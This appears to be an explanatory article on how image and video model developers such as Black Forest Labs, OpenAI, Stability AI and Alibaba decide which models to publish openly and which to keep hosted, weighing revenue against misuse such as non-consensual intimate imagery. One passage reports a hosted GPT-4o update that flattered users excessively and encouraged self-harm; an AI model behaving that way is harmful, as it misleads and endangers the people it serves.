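# How image and video generation developers decide which models to release openly

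## What does it mean to release an image model in tiers?

An image or video generator uses a trained model to make pictures or clips from a written description, called a prompt. The company that trained the model can publish it as a file for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. Many developers do both, giving away one model and charging for a stronger one in the same family, as the German company Black Forest Labs does with FLUX. A developer that publishes its weaker models and withholds its stronger ones is practicing capability-gated openness.

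### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow models. In *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models*, Lai, Song and colleagues treat both as the same method of gradually changing random noise until it looks like real data, but with different prediction targets.

Training starts with ruining pictures, which is easier than making them. *Generative Models of Images* (Isola, 2023) compares this to popping a balloon animal full of coloured gas, which drifts outwards until no shape is left. A training program does the same to a huge collection of pictures by adding noise, and the model learns to reverse the process.

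In a flow model the ruining follows a straight line. Call the real picture x₀, the pure noise ε, and let t run from 0 to 1. The half-ruined picture is then

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the picture is clean and at t = 1 only static remains. The model receives x_t, the value of t and the caption, and has to predict ε − x₀, the direction that leads from the picture to the noise. Training adjusts the model to shrink the squared error of that prediction, as *NanoFLUX* (2026) sets out. To make a new picture, the program draws fresh noise and repeats one small step, which *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) gives as

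x_next = x_now + (t_next − t_now)·v(x_now, t_now, prompt)

Here v is the model's predicted direction. Since t falls from 1 to 0, the bracket is negative, and each step moves away from noise and towards a clean picture. The model receives the prompt as a list of numbers computed from its words, which influences the direction at every step. The starting noise determines the details the prompt doesn't specify, such as the bird's pose or the colour of the sky, so the same prompt can give a different picture each time.

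Running the diffusion process on every pixel would be slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) ran it on a compressed version of the image instead, which took far less computation. Stable Diffusion grew out of that work, and its open release in 2022 started most of the present argument about releasing image models openly.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it returns for a given input. The downloadable version of FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor from Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion weights. At two bytes each, they make a file of about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

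### What changes when someone holds the file

A hosted model runs only on servers that its developer controls or licenses. Every prompt passes through those servers, so the developer can log it, block it, close the user's account or take the model down. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can generate pictures on a home computer without the developer knowing.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish models with open weights: more people can get the model, they can customise it more freely, they can run it locally, the developer cannot take it back, and the developer cannot easily monitor or moderate its use. Several of these properties are also benefits. A hospital can use the model without sending patient data to anyone, and a researcher can rerun an experiment years later on exactly the same version.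 How much oversight the developer loses depends on where the model runs. Many people use open models through commercial hosting platforms, which know what they are serving and could cooperate with the developer, but there is no such intermediary when someone runs a model on a private machine.

Two OpenAI releases show how publishing a model's weights limits the developer's ability to recall it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, a text model whose published weights were being downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI could have stopped distributing the file, but existing copies would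 have kept working. Publishing the weights also makes content filters optional. These are separate programs that block prompts or finished images, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. Only safeguards built into the weights come with the file, and anyone who has the file can alter those by retraining the model.

Hardware requirements restrict access to image models less than access to large language models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people have the equipment, money and skill to use). By their estimate, running Meta's open text model Llama 3.1 405B at home takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. Kapoor and colleagues note that many prominent image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook. For these models, publishing the weights comes close to giving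 everyone access, and simple apps built on top remove the need for skill.

Free modification covers several different operations, all of them with ordinary uses.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. *DreamBooth* (2022) showed that three to five pictures of a subject are enough for a model to learn to generate new images of it. For example, a model fine-tuned on a few photographs of someone's dog can draw that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit.

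An adapter, often called a LoRA after the most common technique, is a small add-on file that has a similar effect without changing the original weights. An illustrator might train one on her own watercolours and load it whenever she wants the model to imitate her style. People trade adapters in large numbers because the files are small and cheap to make.

Distillation trains a smaller or faster model to imitate a larger or slower one. *NanoFLUX* describes compressing a 17-billion-parameter FLUX model to 2.4 billion parameters so that it can run on a phone. Developers also distil for speed. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary flow model evaluates its network 50 to 250 times per picture, and distillation reduces that number.

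Image editing starts from an uploaded picture. In one of Batifol and colleagues' demonstrations, a user uploads a photograph of a woman, asks for her to be taking a selfie in the streets of Freiburg, and then asks for snow. Her face, pose and clothes stay consistent throughout. Reproducing a specific person used to require fine-tuning or an adapter, but this kind of editor does it from a single photograph with no extra training.

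### Three things "tier" can mean

A release tier is a model, or a group of models in one product family, with the same form of access and the same licence. In everyday use, the word "tier" conflates a model's capability, form of access and licence terms. These often change together across a price list, but they can vary independently.

In 2022, two developers gave the public different levels of access to similarly capable image models. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion appeared within a few months of each other, and both made near-photographic images from text. People could use DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's interface, but they could download Stable Diffusion. A more capable model can also have a less restrictive licence. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Alibaba restricted the smallest and largest of the Qwen 2.5 text models they discuss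 (3 billion and 72 billion parameters) to research use. Alibaba released the stronger successor, Qwen3, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use.

The standard reference on access is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) by Irene Solaiman, who works at the model-sharing company Hugging Face. It sets out six levels of access in place of a choice between "open" and "closed".

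| Level | What outsiders get | Example at its original release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access at each step of a planned period | OpenAI's text model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat interface | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's text model GPT-3 |
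| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's text model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's text model BLOOM |

More open releases are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Most "open" models are what Solaiman calls downloadable rather than fully open, since few developers publish their training data. A developer can also restrict several of these levels to chosen users, for instance by licensing the weights privately to a partner. Solaiman considers this gating a useful barrier, but an unreliable one for downloads because a recipient can pass the file on.

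Unlike the other levels in the list, staged release describes how access changes over time. It is easy to confuse with capability gating. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a report for OpenAI, documents the original case, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its research partners looked for misuse and used what they learned from the smaller versions to make decisions about releasing the larger ones.

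Staged release and capability gating differ in what happens to the withheld model. In a staged release, the developer holds a model back to learn something and releases that same model if the findings are reassuring. Under capability gating, the developer may never release it and may publish only weaker related models. The two can look the same at first, as with GPT-2 in June 2019, when the weaker models were public and the stronger ones were withheld. A developer who stages a release has to justify the delay, but one who gates by capability has to explain why the stronger model should stay closed even after the delay has served its purpose.

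A staged release can also fail simply because someone leaks the weights. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Licence gating, in which the developer publishes the weights but forbids certain uses in the accompanying terms, is an even weaker control. Stable Diffusion came with a licence like this. Such terms can bind a company that has a legal department and a reputation to protect, but they do little against an anonymous individual, because the developer cannot see the breach and would have to pay for a lawsuit if it could. Licences are better at determining who pays for the model, and much of what looks like safety tiering in this industry may serve that purpose instead.

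### Why the argument is mostly about sexual imagery

Two kinds of abuse come up throughout the debate. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude pictures of a real person made or shared without their consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual abuse imagery of children, whether photographed or generated. The two overlap when a generated picture shows a real, recognisable child.

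A release makes such abuse worse only if it adds harm beyond what existing tools already make possible. This added harm is called marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues divide its assessment into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, establishes how much of the harm happens anyway, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

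A model's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A new open image model may add a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, less compared with a hosted version whose filters let some harmful images through, and very little compared with an equally good open model that people downloaded last year. Marginal risk alone does not settle a release decision, because it leaves out the benefits.

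Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework in early 2024 and judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery, because users could fine-tune a model to produce sexual images of a specific person, and even a non-expert could then use it. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. They also examined seven earlier studies of different misuses, including disinformation, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

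The original fear was disinformation. OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 partly because they could be used to write fake news, then found people discussing misuse but minimal evidence of anyone doing it. GPT-2 was a text model, and primitive by present standards, so the finding is weak evidence about today's image generators. But false news also needs an audience that believes it, and propagandists already had plenty of tools. A sexual picture of a classmate, by contrast, can do harm once one person has made it and a few others have seen it.

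Copyright disputes matter less to the choice between tiers, because much of the disagreement is about copying artists' work for training, which happens before a developer decides whether to publish the weights.

Open models in particular have a record of being used to make abusive sexual imagery. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022, the closed DALL-E 2 and the open Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of chosen individuals, whereas derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because OpenAI had also filtered explicit images out of its training data, while Stability AI had trained on loosely curated web images. Still, the main American clearing house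 for child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023, though the count includes other offences such as grooming guides. The researchers see the same pattern beginning with video.

Non-consensual intimate imagery is also hard to prevent technically, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Solaiman points out that a filter may not be able to tell consensual from non-consensual content, or sexual content from non-sexual nudity. A developer who wants to stop this abuse therefore has to either suppress sexual imagery in general or control how users use photographs of real people, and the second option requires a server that the developer controls.

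## How does Black Forest Labs divide its models?

Black Forest Labs has sold access to some of its models and published the weights of others since it launched in August 2024. Each generation of its FLUX family has combined hosted models with related models that anyone can download, which makes FLUX a clear example of release tiers in image generation. The company's team had earlier worked on latent diffusion and Stable Diffusion, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation with FLUX 3* (2026).

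### FLUX.1 and FLUX.2

*Out of the Black Forest*, an article about the launch of FLUX.1, describes three versions. The hosted version, pro, cost about 5.5 cents per image, and Black Forest Labs did not disclose the model's size. The company distilled pro into dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, and published dev's weights for non-commercial use. The third version, schnell (German for "fast"), was built for speed and also had 12 billion parameters, but its Apache 2.0 licence let businesses use it for free.

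The company split its image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, in much the same way in 2025. It sold a [pro] version to businesses. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*, the [dev] version was free to download for research and other non-commercial use.

FLUX.2 followed on 25 November 2025 and has more tiers. The table combines Black Forest Labs' documentation with the licence list in its June 2026 help page, *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*

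| FLUX.2 model | Access | Licence | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| [max], [pro] and [flex] | Hosted | Terms of the hosted service | Included in the price of each image |
| [dev], 32 billion parameters | Downloadable | FLUX Non-Commercial | Needs a paid licence |
| [klein] 9B and 9B Base | Downloadable | FLUX Non-Commercial | Needs a paid licence |
| [klein] 4B and 4B Base | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 | Free |

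The hosted models differ mainly as products. In its launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), Black Forest Labs offers [pro] to customers who want high quality quickly and cheaply, and [flex] to those who want to set the number of generation steps themselves, for instance to get small lettering right. The [max] model is not in that announcement but appears in the company's later documentation.

The downloadable models are closely related to the withheld ones. The company derived [dev] from the FLUX.2 base model and made [klein] (German for "small") by distilling the same base model into smaller sizes. It expected [klein] to keep many of the base model's abilities and to outperform models of similar size trained from scratch. Distillation therefore passes some of the strongest model's ability into the published models, even though the company withholds the strongest model itself.

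Each [klein] size comes in two versions. One is fast because it has been trained to generate a picture in only a few steps. The other, Base, has not had this training and suits fine-tuning and building adapters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the model's official description, recommends it for research and custom work where control matters more than speed.

In November 2025, Black Forest Labs announced [klein] as an Apache 2.0 model and mentioned no other licence. When it released the family on 15 January 2026, only the 4-billion-parameter versions had the Apache licence. The 9-billion-parameter versions came under non-commercial terms, according to the company's code repository. A small business could therefore use [klein] commercially for free, but only in the weaker 4-billion-parameter size.

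Even the non-commercial models are easy to get. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry describes [dev] as a gated download on Hugging Face, which means users must accept conditions before downloading it. The index found no list of the model's training data, so [dev] belongs at Solaiman's "downloadable" level rather than "fully open". Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License* also lets users distribute copies and modified versions if they include the licence and display a notice. Seven outside services offered [dev] through their own interfaces at launch, so people without a powerful computer could use it too.

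### FLUX 3

The company announced FLUX 3, its third generation, on 23 July 2026. FLUX 3 learns from images, video and audio together, and it can generate video clips of up to 20 seconds with matching sound. At first, outsiders could use it only through an early access programme, after which the company planned to release each capability separately (Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3*, 2026). ComfyUI Wiki's *FLUX 3* (2026), a guide for users of a popular image-generation program, reported three further steps planned for later in the year: access through a programming interface, weights licensed privately to customers, and an open-weight model called FLUX 3 Dev.

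By October, the company had a hosted image model, FLUX 3 Image. On 15 October, 12 weeks after announcing FLUX 3, it published the weights of a smaller related model, FLUX 3 Image Klein. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) gives the smaller model's size as 5.6 billion parameters. The model can combine up to ten reference pictures and shares several abilities with the full model, including 4K output and edits confined to a marked area. It makes and edits only still pictures, so its release did not give the public FLUX 3's ability to generate video with sound.

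The hardware requirements are modest. At two bytes per parameter, the generator's weights take up 11.2 gigabytes, and a compressed version runs on a home graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. On a high-end home card, the faster version makes a one-megapixel picture in about four seconds. The company's own servers take about four and a half seconds to return one, including time in the queue, so someone with a high-end card gives up little speed by running the model privately.

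Black Forest Labs released Image Klein under a new licence, the FLUX Kommunity License. The company names the licence in its announcement but doesn't explain the terms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether a business can use the model for free, as it can with [klein] 4B, or has to pay, as with [klein] 9B. The terms matter for the tier system because Image Klein outperforms both models.

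Black Forest Labs does not seem to have released FLUX 3 Dev. The company's list of current models, written after Image Klein came out, includes FLUX 3 Video, Image, Image Klein and Action (a model for robots and simulators), but not Dev. The company has until the end of December to release Dev on its original schedule. Image Klein may have taken over part of Dev's role, but Dev's name suggests it would be a larger model, since FLUX.2 [dev] had more than three times as many parameters as the largest FLUX.2 [klein].

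On 3 December 2026, the company launched a stronger hosted model, FLUX 3.1 Image. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), the model ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party ratings and generates a one-megapixel picture in about three seconds. It costs 1.5 cents per picture in fast mode and 3 cents in higher-quality mode. Image Klein, which the company also hosts, starts at 0.9 cents.

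### How long does a withheld model stay ahead?

Image Klein gives a rough measure of how long withholding a model keeps it ahead of those anyone can download. In internal tests, Black Forest Labs rated Image Klein above FLUX.2 [pro], its former flagship, which it had never offered for download. The company released Image Klein for download on 15 October 2026, 324 days after it launched FLUX.2 [pro] on 25 November 2025.

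The company also gives the size of the improvement between its small open models. Image Klein scored 91 Elo points higher than [klein] 9B at generating pictures from text, and 70 points higher at editing. Elo ratings come from chess. To apply them to image models, evaluators show people two pictures made from the same prompt and ask which is better, then give each model a rating that fits the results. On the usual scale, if one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the share of comparisons it should win is

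P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a difference of 91 points, the exponent is −0.2275 and 10^(−0.2275) is about 0.59, so P is 1/1.59, or about 63%. That is a clear improvement, but people would still be expected to choose the older model's picture over Image Klein's in about 37 of every 100 comparisons. For the 70-point difference in editing, P is about 60%. By contrast, raters in the company's early video tests preferred FLUX 3 to a competitor, Luma Ray 3.2, in 93% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of about 450 points.

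[klein] 9B and Image Klein were released nine months apart, so the company's small open models improved by about 10 Elo points per month. If that pace continued, a hosted model that people preferred to the best open one 60% of the time would be about 70 points ahead, and the open models would catch up in roughly seven months. A hosted model that won 75% of comparisons would be about 191 points ahead and would keep its lead for about a year and a half. These figures are only illustrative, because they are based on a single interval and real progress comes in jumps, when a company chooses to release a model.

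The comparison with [pro] warrants caution because the company ran the tests itself and had little to lose by ranking a new model above one it had already replaced. It names only two closed models, FLUX.2 [pro] and Ideogram V4.5. It leaves out FLUX.2 [max], so the strongest FLUX.2 model may have kept its lead for longer. It also leaves out FLUX 3 Image, so it doesn't show how far Image Klein was behind the hosted model of its own generation. The third-party ranking of FLUX 3.1 doesn't provide this information either, because a rise of 14 places could reflect a small difference in quality if many models have similar ratings, or a large one if their ratings are far apart.

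Elo ratings also measure which picture people prefer, which is only loosely related to how much harm a model could do. A model can gain points for sharper lettering or more attractive lighting. Abuse involving real people depends more on whether a model can preserve someone's face from an uploaded photograph, which Kontext's published [dev] version could already do in 2025. A hosted model can therefore be rated well above an open one that already has the ability that matters most for this kind of abuse.

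Even with these reservations, the results show that a model's size is a poor long-term basis for deciding what to publish. In January 2026, Black Forest Labs gave its 4-billion-parameter model a freer licence than its 9-billion-parameter one. By October, it had a model that clearly outperformed the 9-billion-parameter one with 38% fewer parameters. A rule allowing the release of any model under 6 billion parameters would have covered a modest model in January and one better than the old flagship in October.

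The FLUX releases also blur the distinction between staged release and capability gating. FLUX.2 [pro] has stayed private, consistent with capability gating. But within a year the public had an open model whose images were rated at least as highly, much as if the company had released [pro] itself after a delay. The hosted service moved ahead again when FLUX 3.1 arrived seven weeks after Image Klein, and the company has to keep renewing this lead because the lead is what it sells.

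### The company's reasons

Black Forest Labs calls its approach "open core", a term from the software business for giving away a basic product and charging for a fuller version or related services. In its FLUX.2 announcement, the company argued that researchers, artists and developers everywhere should shape the technology, and that open models encourage experiments, invite scrutiny and lower costs. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) adds that openness supports competition and security. By the company's count, its founding team had contributed three of the four most popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, with more than 400 million downloads in total.

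This argument best explains the freest tier. Under Apache 2.0, anyone can build on [klein] 4B without asking permission, and the Base version makes it easier to adapt. The company also released the FLUX.2 autoencoder, which compresses pictures before the model works on them, under the same licence. But openness alone doesn't explain why the company hasn't published [pro], a stronger model that developers could do more with.

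Much of that reason is financial. The company wrote that it had set out to make open innovation "sustainable", with paid services for customers who need scale, reliability and customisation. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that the company had reached $96 million in annualised revenue by August 2025, and reports that it signed a $140 million contract with Meta the following month. Customers are less likely to pay for a hosted model if they can download an equally good one for free, so keeping some models hosted-only protects this income. In the FLUX.2 announcement, the company gave no safety reason for keeping [pro] private.

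The company also licenses FLUX weights privately to businesses, which can fine-tune them on their own data and run the resulting models on their own machines. In the FLUX 3.1 announcement, it presents private weights as a way to get a specialised model for high-volume work. Private licensing is also compatible with some caution about safety, because the company knows who has the weights and can hold customers to a contract.

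Income also explains most of the difference between the non-commercial and Apache licences. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing*, a help page from September 2025, lists a standard commercial licence for running open-weight FLUX models at $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each additional image. A hobbyist using the same weights at home would pay nothing, while an online shop making 300,000 product pictures a month would pay $2,999 on top of the cost of its own computers.

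Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, paying customers must also report figures such as how many images they generate, or run tracking software if the company requires it. When the licence ends, they must delete the model and anything they have made from it. These terms give the company some oversight of its customers, who are probably the users least likely to make abusive images.

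The company defends its licences partly on safety grounds, saying that its most capable open-weight models come with enforceable terms that forbid unlawful use and require filters. That could justify stricter terms for [dev] and [klein] 9B than for [klein] 4B. The company also says that tests by Cinder, an outside firm, informed its decision to release the FLUX.2 models. But it reports that the [klein] models as a group had the fewest vulnerabilities, and it gives no test result explaining why the 9B version needed stricter terms than the 4B. Revenue is a simpler explanation for the difference, since businesses have more reason to pay for the better model.

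Safety has a clearer role in the timing of releases. Black Forest Labs said early access to FLUX 3 was meant to support a smooth rollout, user feedback and "rigorous safety-testing". Such testing matters most for open weights, which the company accepts it cannot fully withdraw. According to movetheneedle.news, Cinder evaluated both versions of Image Klein.

Early access also helps Black Forest Labs sell its models. The company's *How Envato Built Its Creative AI Engine on FLUX* (2026) describes how Envato, a subscription service for designers, received early access to new models and private connections for testing their speed. Envato had FLUX.2 running in its product on launch day, and FLUX has since produced more than 51 million images there. Early access gave Envato a head start over competitors and Black Forest Labs a user to learn from.

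Safety testing can explain why the company delays a release, but not why it has kept [pro] private ever since. The company has a commercial reason to withhold the model for as long as customers will pay for it. That reason weakens once a better model is free, and Image Klein is now free and better than FLUX.2 [pro]. To justify withholding [pro] indefinitely on safety grounds, the company would have to identify harms that remain after testing and that the weaker published models do not already make possible. It has not made that case in its release announcements. In *Capable, Open, and Safe*, it argues instead that high performance, openness and safety are compatible.

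## Where do other developers draw the line, and why?

Black Forest Labs sells some models and gives others away, whereas in 2022 OpenAI and Stability AI each chose one approach. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers, and four months later Stability AI published the weights of the similarly capable Stable Diffusion. Both companies explained their choices at the time, and their reasons recur in most later release decisions.

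### The two choices of 2022

OpenAI cited safety as its reason for limiting access to DALL·E 2. According to *DALL·E 2*, the page that introduced the model, the company first admitted a limited number of trusted users, watched how they used the model, and let in more people as it gained confidence in its safety systems. It had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, and it tried to prevent the model from generating lifelike faces of real people. Filters blocked prompts and uploads that seemed to break the rules, while software and staff monitored use. Kamachee and colleagues note that people also had to register with a verified email address and state their intended use.

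Hosting DALL·E 2 let OpenAI measure misuse. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that users had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations, or fewer than about 1.5 in every 10,000 images downloaded or shared. OpenAI closed the accounts responsible and then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week. The rate probably makes the model look safer than it was, because OpenAI had picked the users and could count only what its systems detected. But Stability AI could not have produced a rough equivalent for people running Stable Diffusion at home.

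Hosting also let OpenAI charge for images. NPR (2022) reported that users in the public trial in July got 50 free images in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could then buy 115 more for $15, or about 13 cents each. OpenAI did not give income as a reason for hosting the model, but the prices make it an obvious second motive.

Stability AI wanted as many people as possible to have Stable Diffusion. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* spoke of "democratizing image generation" and of an open ecosystem of further models. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so it ran on an ordinary gaming computer. More than 10,000 testers were already making 1.7 million images a day, so two days of testing produced more images than DALL-E 2's users had made by mid-May. OpenAI had capped its early users at 50 images a day to limit the load on its servers, whereas publishing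 Stable Diffusion's weights moved that load onto other people's machines.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the download included a content filter that was on by default but that users could readily adjust, and the licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that Stability AI had tested the model for non-consensual intimate imagery before releasing it.

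Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, also made a political case. In *Generative AI is Here. Who Should Control It?*, an October 2022 New York Times podcast episode, he called Stable Diffusion "one of the ultimate tools for freedom of expression". He told Smith (2023), in *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, that OpenAI had shut out everyone in Ukraine, and that a whole country would have no access to such tools if OpenAI were the only provider. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it difficult to offer its products there.

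In the same interview, Mostaque predicted that people in countries such as India and Thailand would mostly use his models, because rival companies kept theirs "gated". He planned to keep the core model free and charge businesses for a larger-scale, customised service. He responded to reports of pornography and deepfakes by saying that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird".

Mostaque did not deny that people would abuse an open model, so evidence of abuse could not settle the argument by itself. OpenAI and Stability AI disagreed about who should decide what people may make with an image generator, and about how much abuse to tolerate so that no single company makes that decision. Both intended to sell a hosted service, so their disagreement was not about money.

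### Alibaba closes its video models

The Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company Alibaba has taken both approaches with its Wan family of video generators. It released Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 under Apache 2.0 in 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *Wan* entry records no training code and no description of the training data for Wan 2.2, so the model could be downloaded but was not fully open. The two versions still drew more than 30 million downloads, according to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026).

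Alibaba then launched Wan 2.5 as a hosted model. The Decoder's *Alibabas Wan2.5-Preview lets users turn photos and text prompts into videos* reports that it makes ten-second clips with matching sound and costs software developers 5 to 15 cents per second, compared with 15 to 40 cents for Google's Veo 3. Alibaba did not respond to requests for the code. Wan 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 were also hosted. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026) gives a price of 20 cents per second for high definition, or $6 for a 30-second clip.

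The table lists Alibaba's main video releases alongside the image models it published. Where Alibaba has not confirmed a date, the table gives the approximate month.

| Model | Makes | Released | Access | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | Video | February 2025 | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | Video | July 2025 | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen-Image | Images | August 2025 | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 |
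| Wan 2.5 | Video with sound | About September 2025 | Hosted | None |
| Wan 2.6 | Video | About December 2025 | Hosted | None |
| Wan 2.7 | Video with sound | About April 2026 | Hosted | None |
| Wan-Dancer | Dance video from music | July 2026 | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 |
| Wan 3.0 | Video | August 2026 | Hosted | None |
| Wan-Animate-2 | Character animation | August 2026 | Downloadable | Apache 2.0 |
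| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Images | September 2026 | Downloadable | Research licence |

Websites contradict one another about the later Wan models. Some claim that Alibaba released part of Wan 2.7 after users complained, and others claim that it published Wan 3.0 in April 2026, four months before the model came out. Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026) checked these claims against Alibaba's official pages on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. On 20 August, those pages held 33 public repositories, and the highest version number among them was 2.2.

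Atlas Cloud rents out access to Wan 2.7, so it benefits if people believe they can't download the model. But anyone can repeat its check, and Jordamøn had already reported in April that versions 2.5 to 2.7 were available only as hosted services. Atlas Cloud checked two weeks after Wan 3.0 appeared, so there may have been a release since then.

Alibaba's earlier open releases had misled people about its plans. *Wan 3.0 Ecosystem Signals* (2026), an article a Hugging Face user published on 29 July, cited the Apache licences on those releases as evidence that Wan would probably stay fully open. Alibaba launched Wan 3.0 as a hosted service eight days later.

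The day after that launch, Alibaba published the weights of Wan-Animate-2, which makes a character move like the performer in a reference video. Atlas Cloud infers that Alibaba sells its general-purpose generators and gives away specialised ones that keep outside developers working with Wan. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba instead says it will keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the most capable versions for paying customers. This is capability-gated openness, though Alibaba describes it in terms of size and price.

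### Its image models partly reopen

Alibaba released its first image model, the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image, under an Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2025, *Qwen-Image*). In spring 2026, it launched an improved image model without releasing the weights, which Jordamøn took as part of a general retreat from openness. Then in September, the company published Qwen-Image-2.1, which generates and edits pictures.

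Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has only 7 billion parameters. Martindale (2026), in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*, reports that it can make a picture in under 30 seconds on an RTX 3090, a home graphics card from 2020. Martindale also reports that it beats Google's hosted Nano Banana 2.0 in Alibaba's own tests. Companies choose which of their own tests to publicise, so the ranking needs outside confirmation. If it is roughly right, Alibaba has given the public an image model about as good as one that Google sells.

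Businesses could build products on Alibaba's first Qwen-Image for free, but the licence for Qwen-Image-2.1 is tighter. According to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026), anyone may use the new model for research, but commercial users need a separate licence from Alibaba.

*Qwen Image Models by Alibaba*, a catalogue page updated on 17 October 2026, lists three other image models, Qwen-Image-2.0, Qwen-Image-3.0 and Qwen-Image-Max, as available only through Alibaba's cloud services. The image family therefore looks much like FLUX, with a small downloadable model under a restrictive licence and several hosted ones. The version numbers suggest that 3.0 is more capable than 2.1, but they don't measure capability.

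Alibaba has not explained why it reopened its image line but left its main video line closed, though the market suggests two possible reasons. A 30-second Wan 3.0 clip costs as much as 400 pictures from FLUX 3.1 Image in its fast mode, so a developer could lose far more income per use by giving away a video model than an image model. Competition may also matter, since an image developer that releases no open models can lose users to FLUX.

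### Other ways to divide models

Lightricks, an Israeli company that makes photo and video apps, publishes the weights of its video model LTX-2. Its *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026) lets individuals and small firms use the model for free, but organisations with annual revenue of $10 million or more must buy a licence. A company that uses the model commercially without a required licence owes the unpaid fees plus a penalty of twice that amount. The agreement also bars anyone from building a product that competes directly with Lightricks' own unless they buy a commercial licence.

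The same agreement forbids deepfakes of people who have not consented and disabling safety features. Lightricks also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, which would be hard to do on an offline computer. As with other licences, the payment terms are easier to enforce than the rules on misuse.

On 11 August 2026, five days after Wan 3.0 appeared, Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2.5, which generates video and sound together at up to 4K resolution. Atlas Cloud names it as the main open alternative to Wan 3.0, even though Atlas Cloud sells hosted video. Lightricks lets everyone download this strong video model but charges large customers for it.

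Tencent and Stability AI also publish video models. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month and identified ten popular families. The ten included Tencent's HunyuanVideo and two from Stability AI, Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera. Stability AI was therefore still a significant source of open models three years after it published Stable Diffusion.

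Two more of the ten, SeedVR2 and AnimateDiff-Lightning, came from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Like Alibaba, ByteDance gives away useful secondary models but keeps its flagship video generator, Seedance, hosted and sells access to it, including through outside platforms such as Atlas Cloud.

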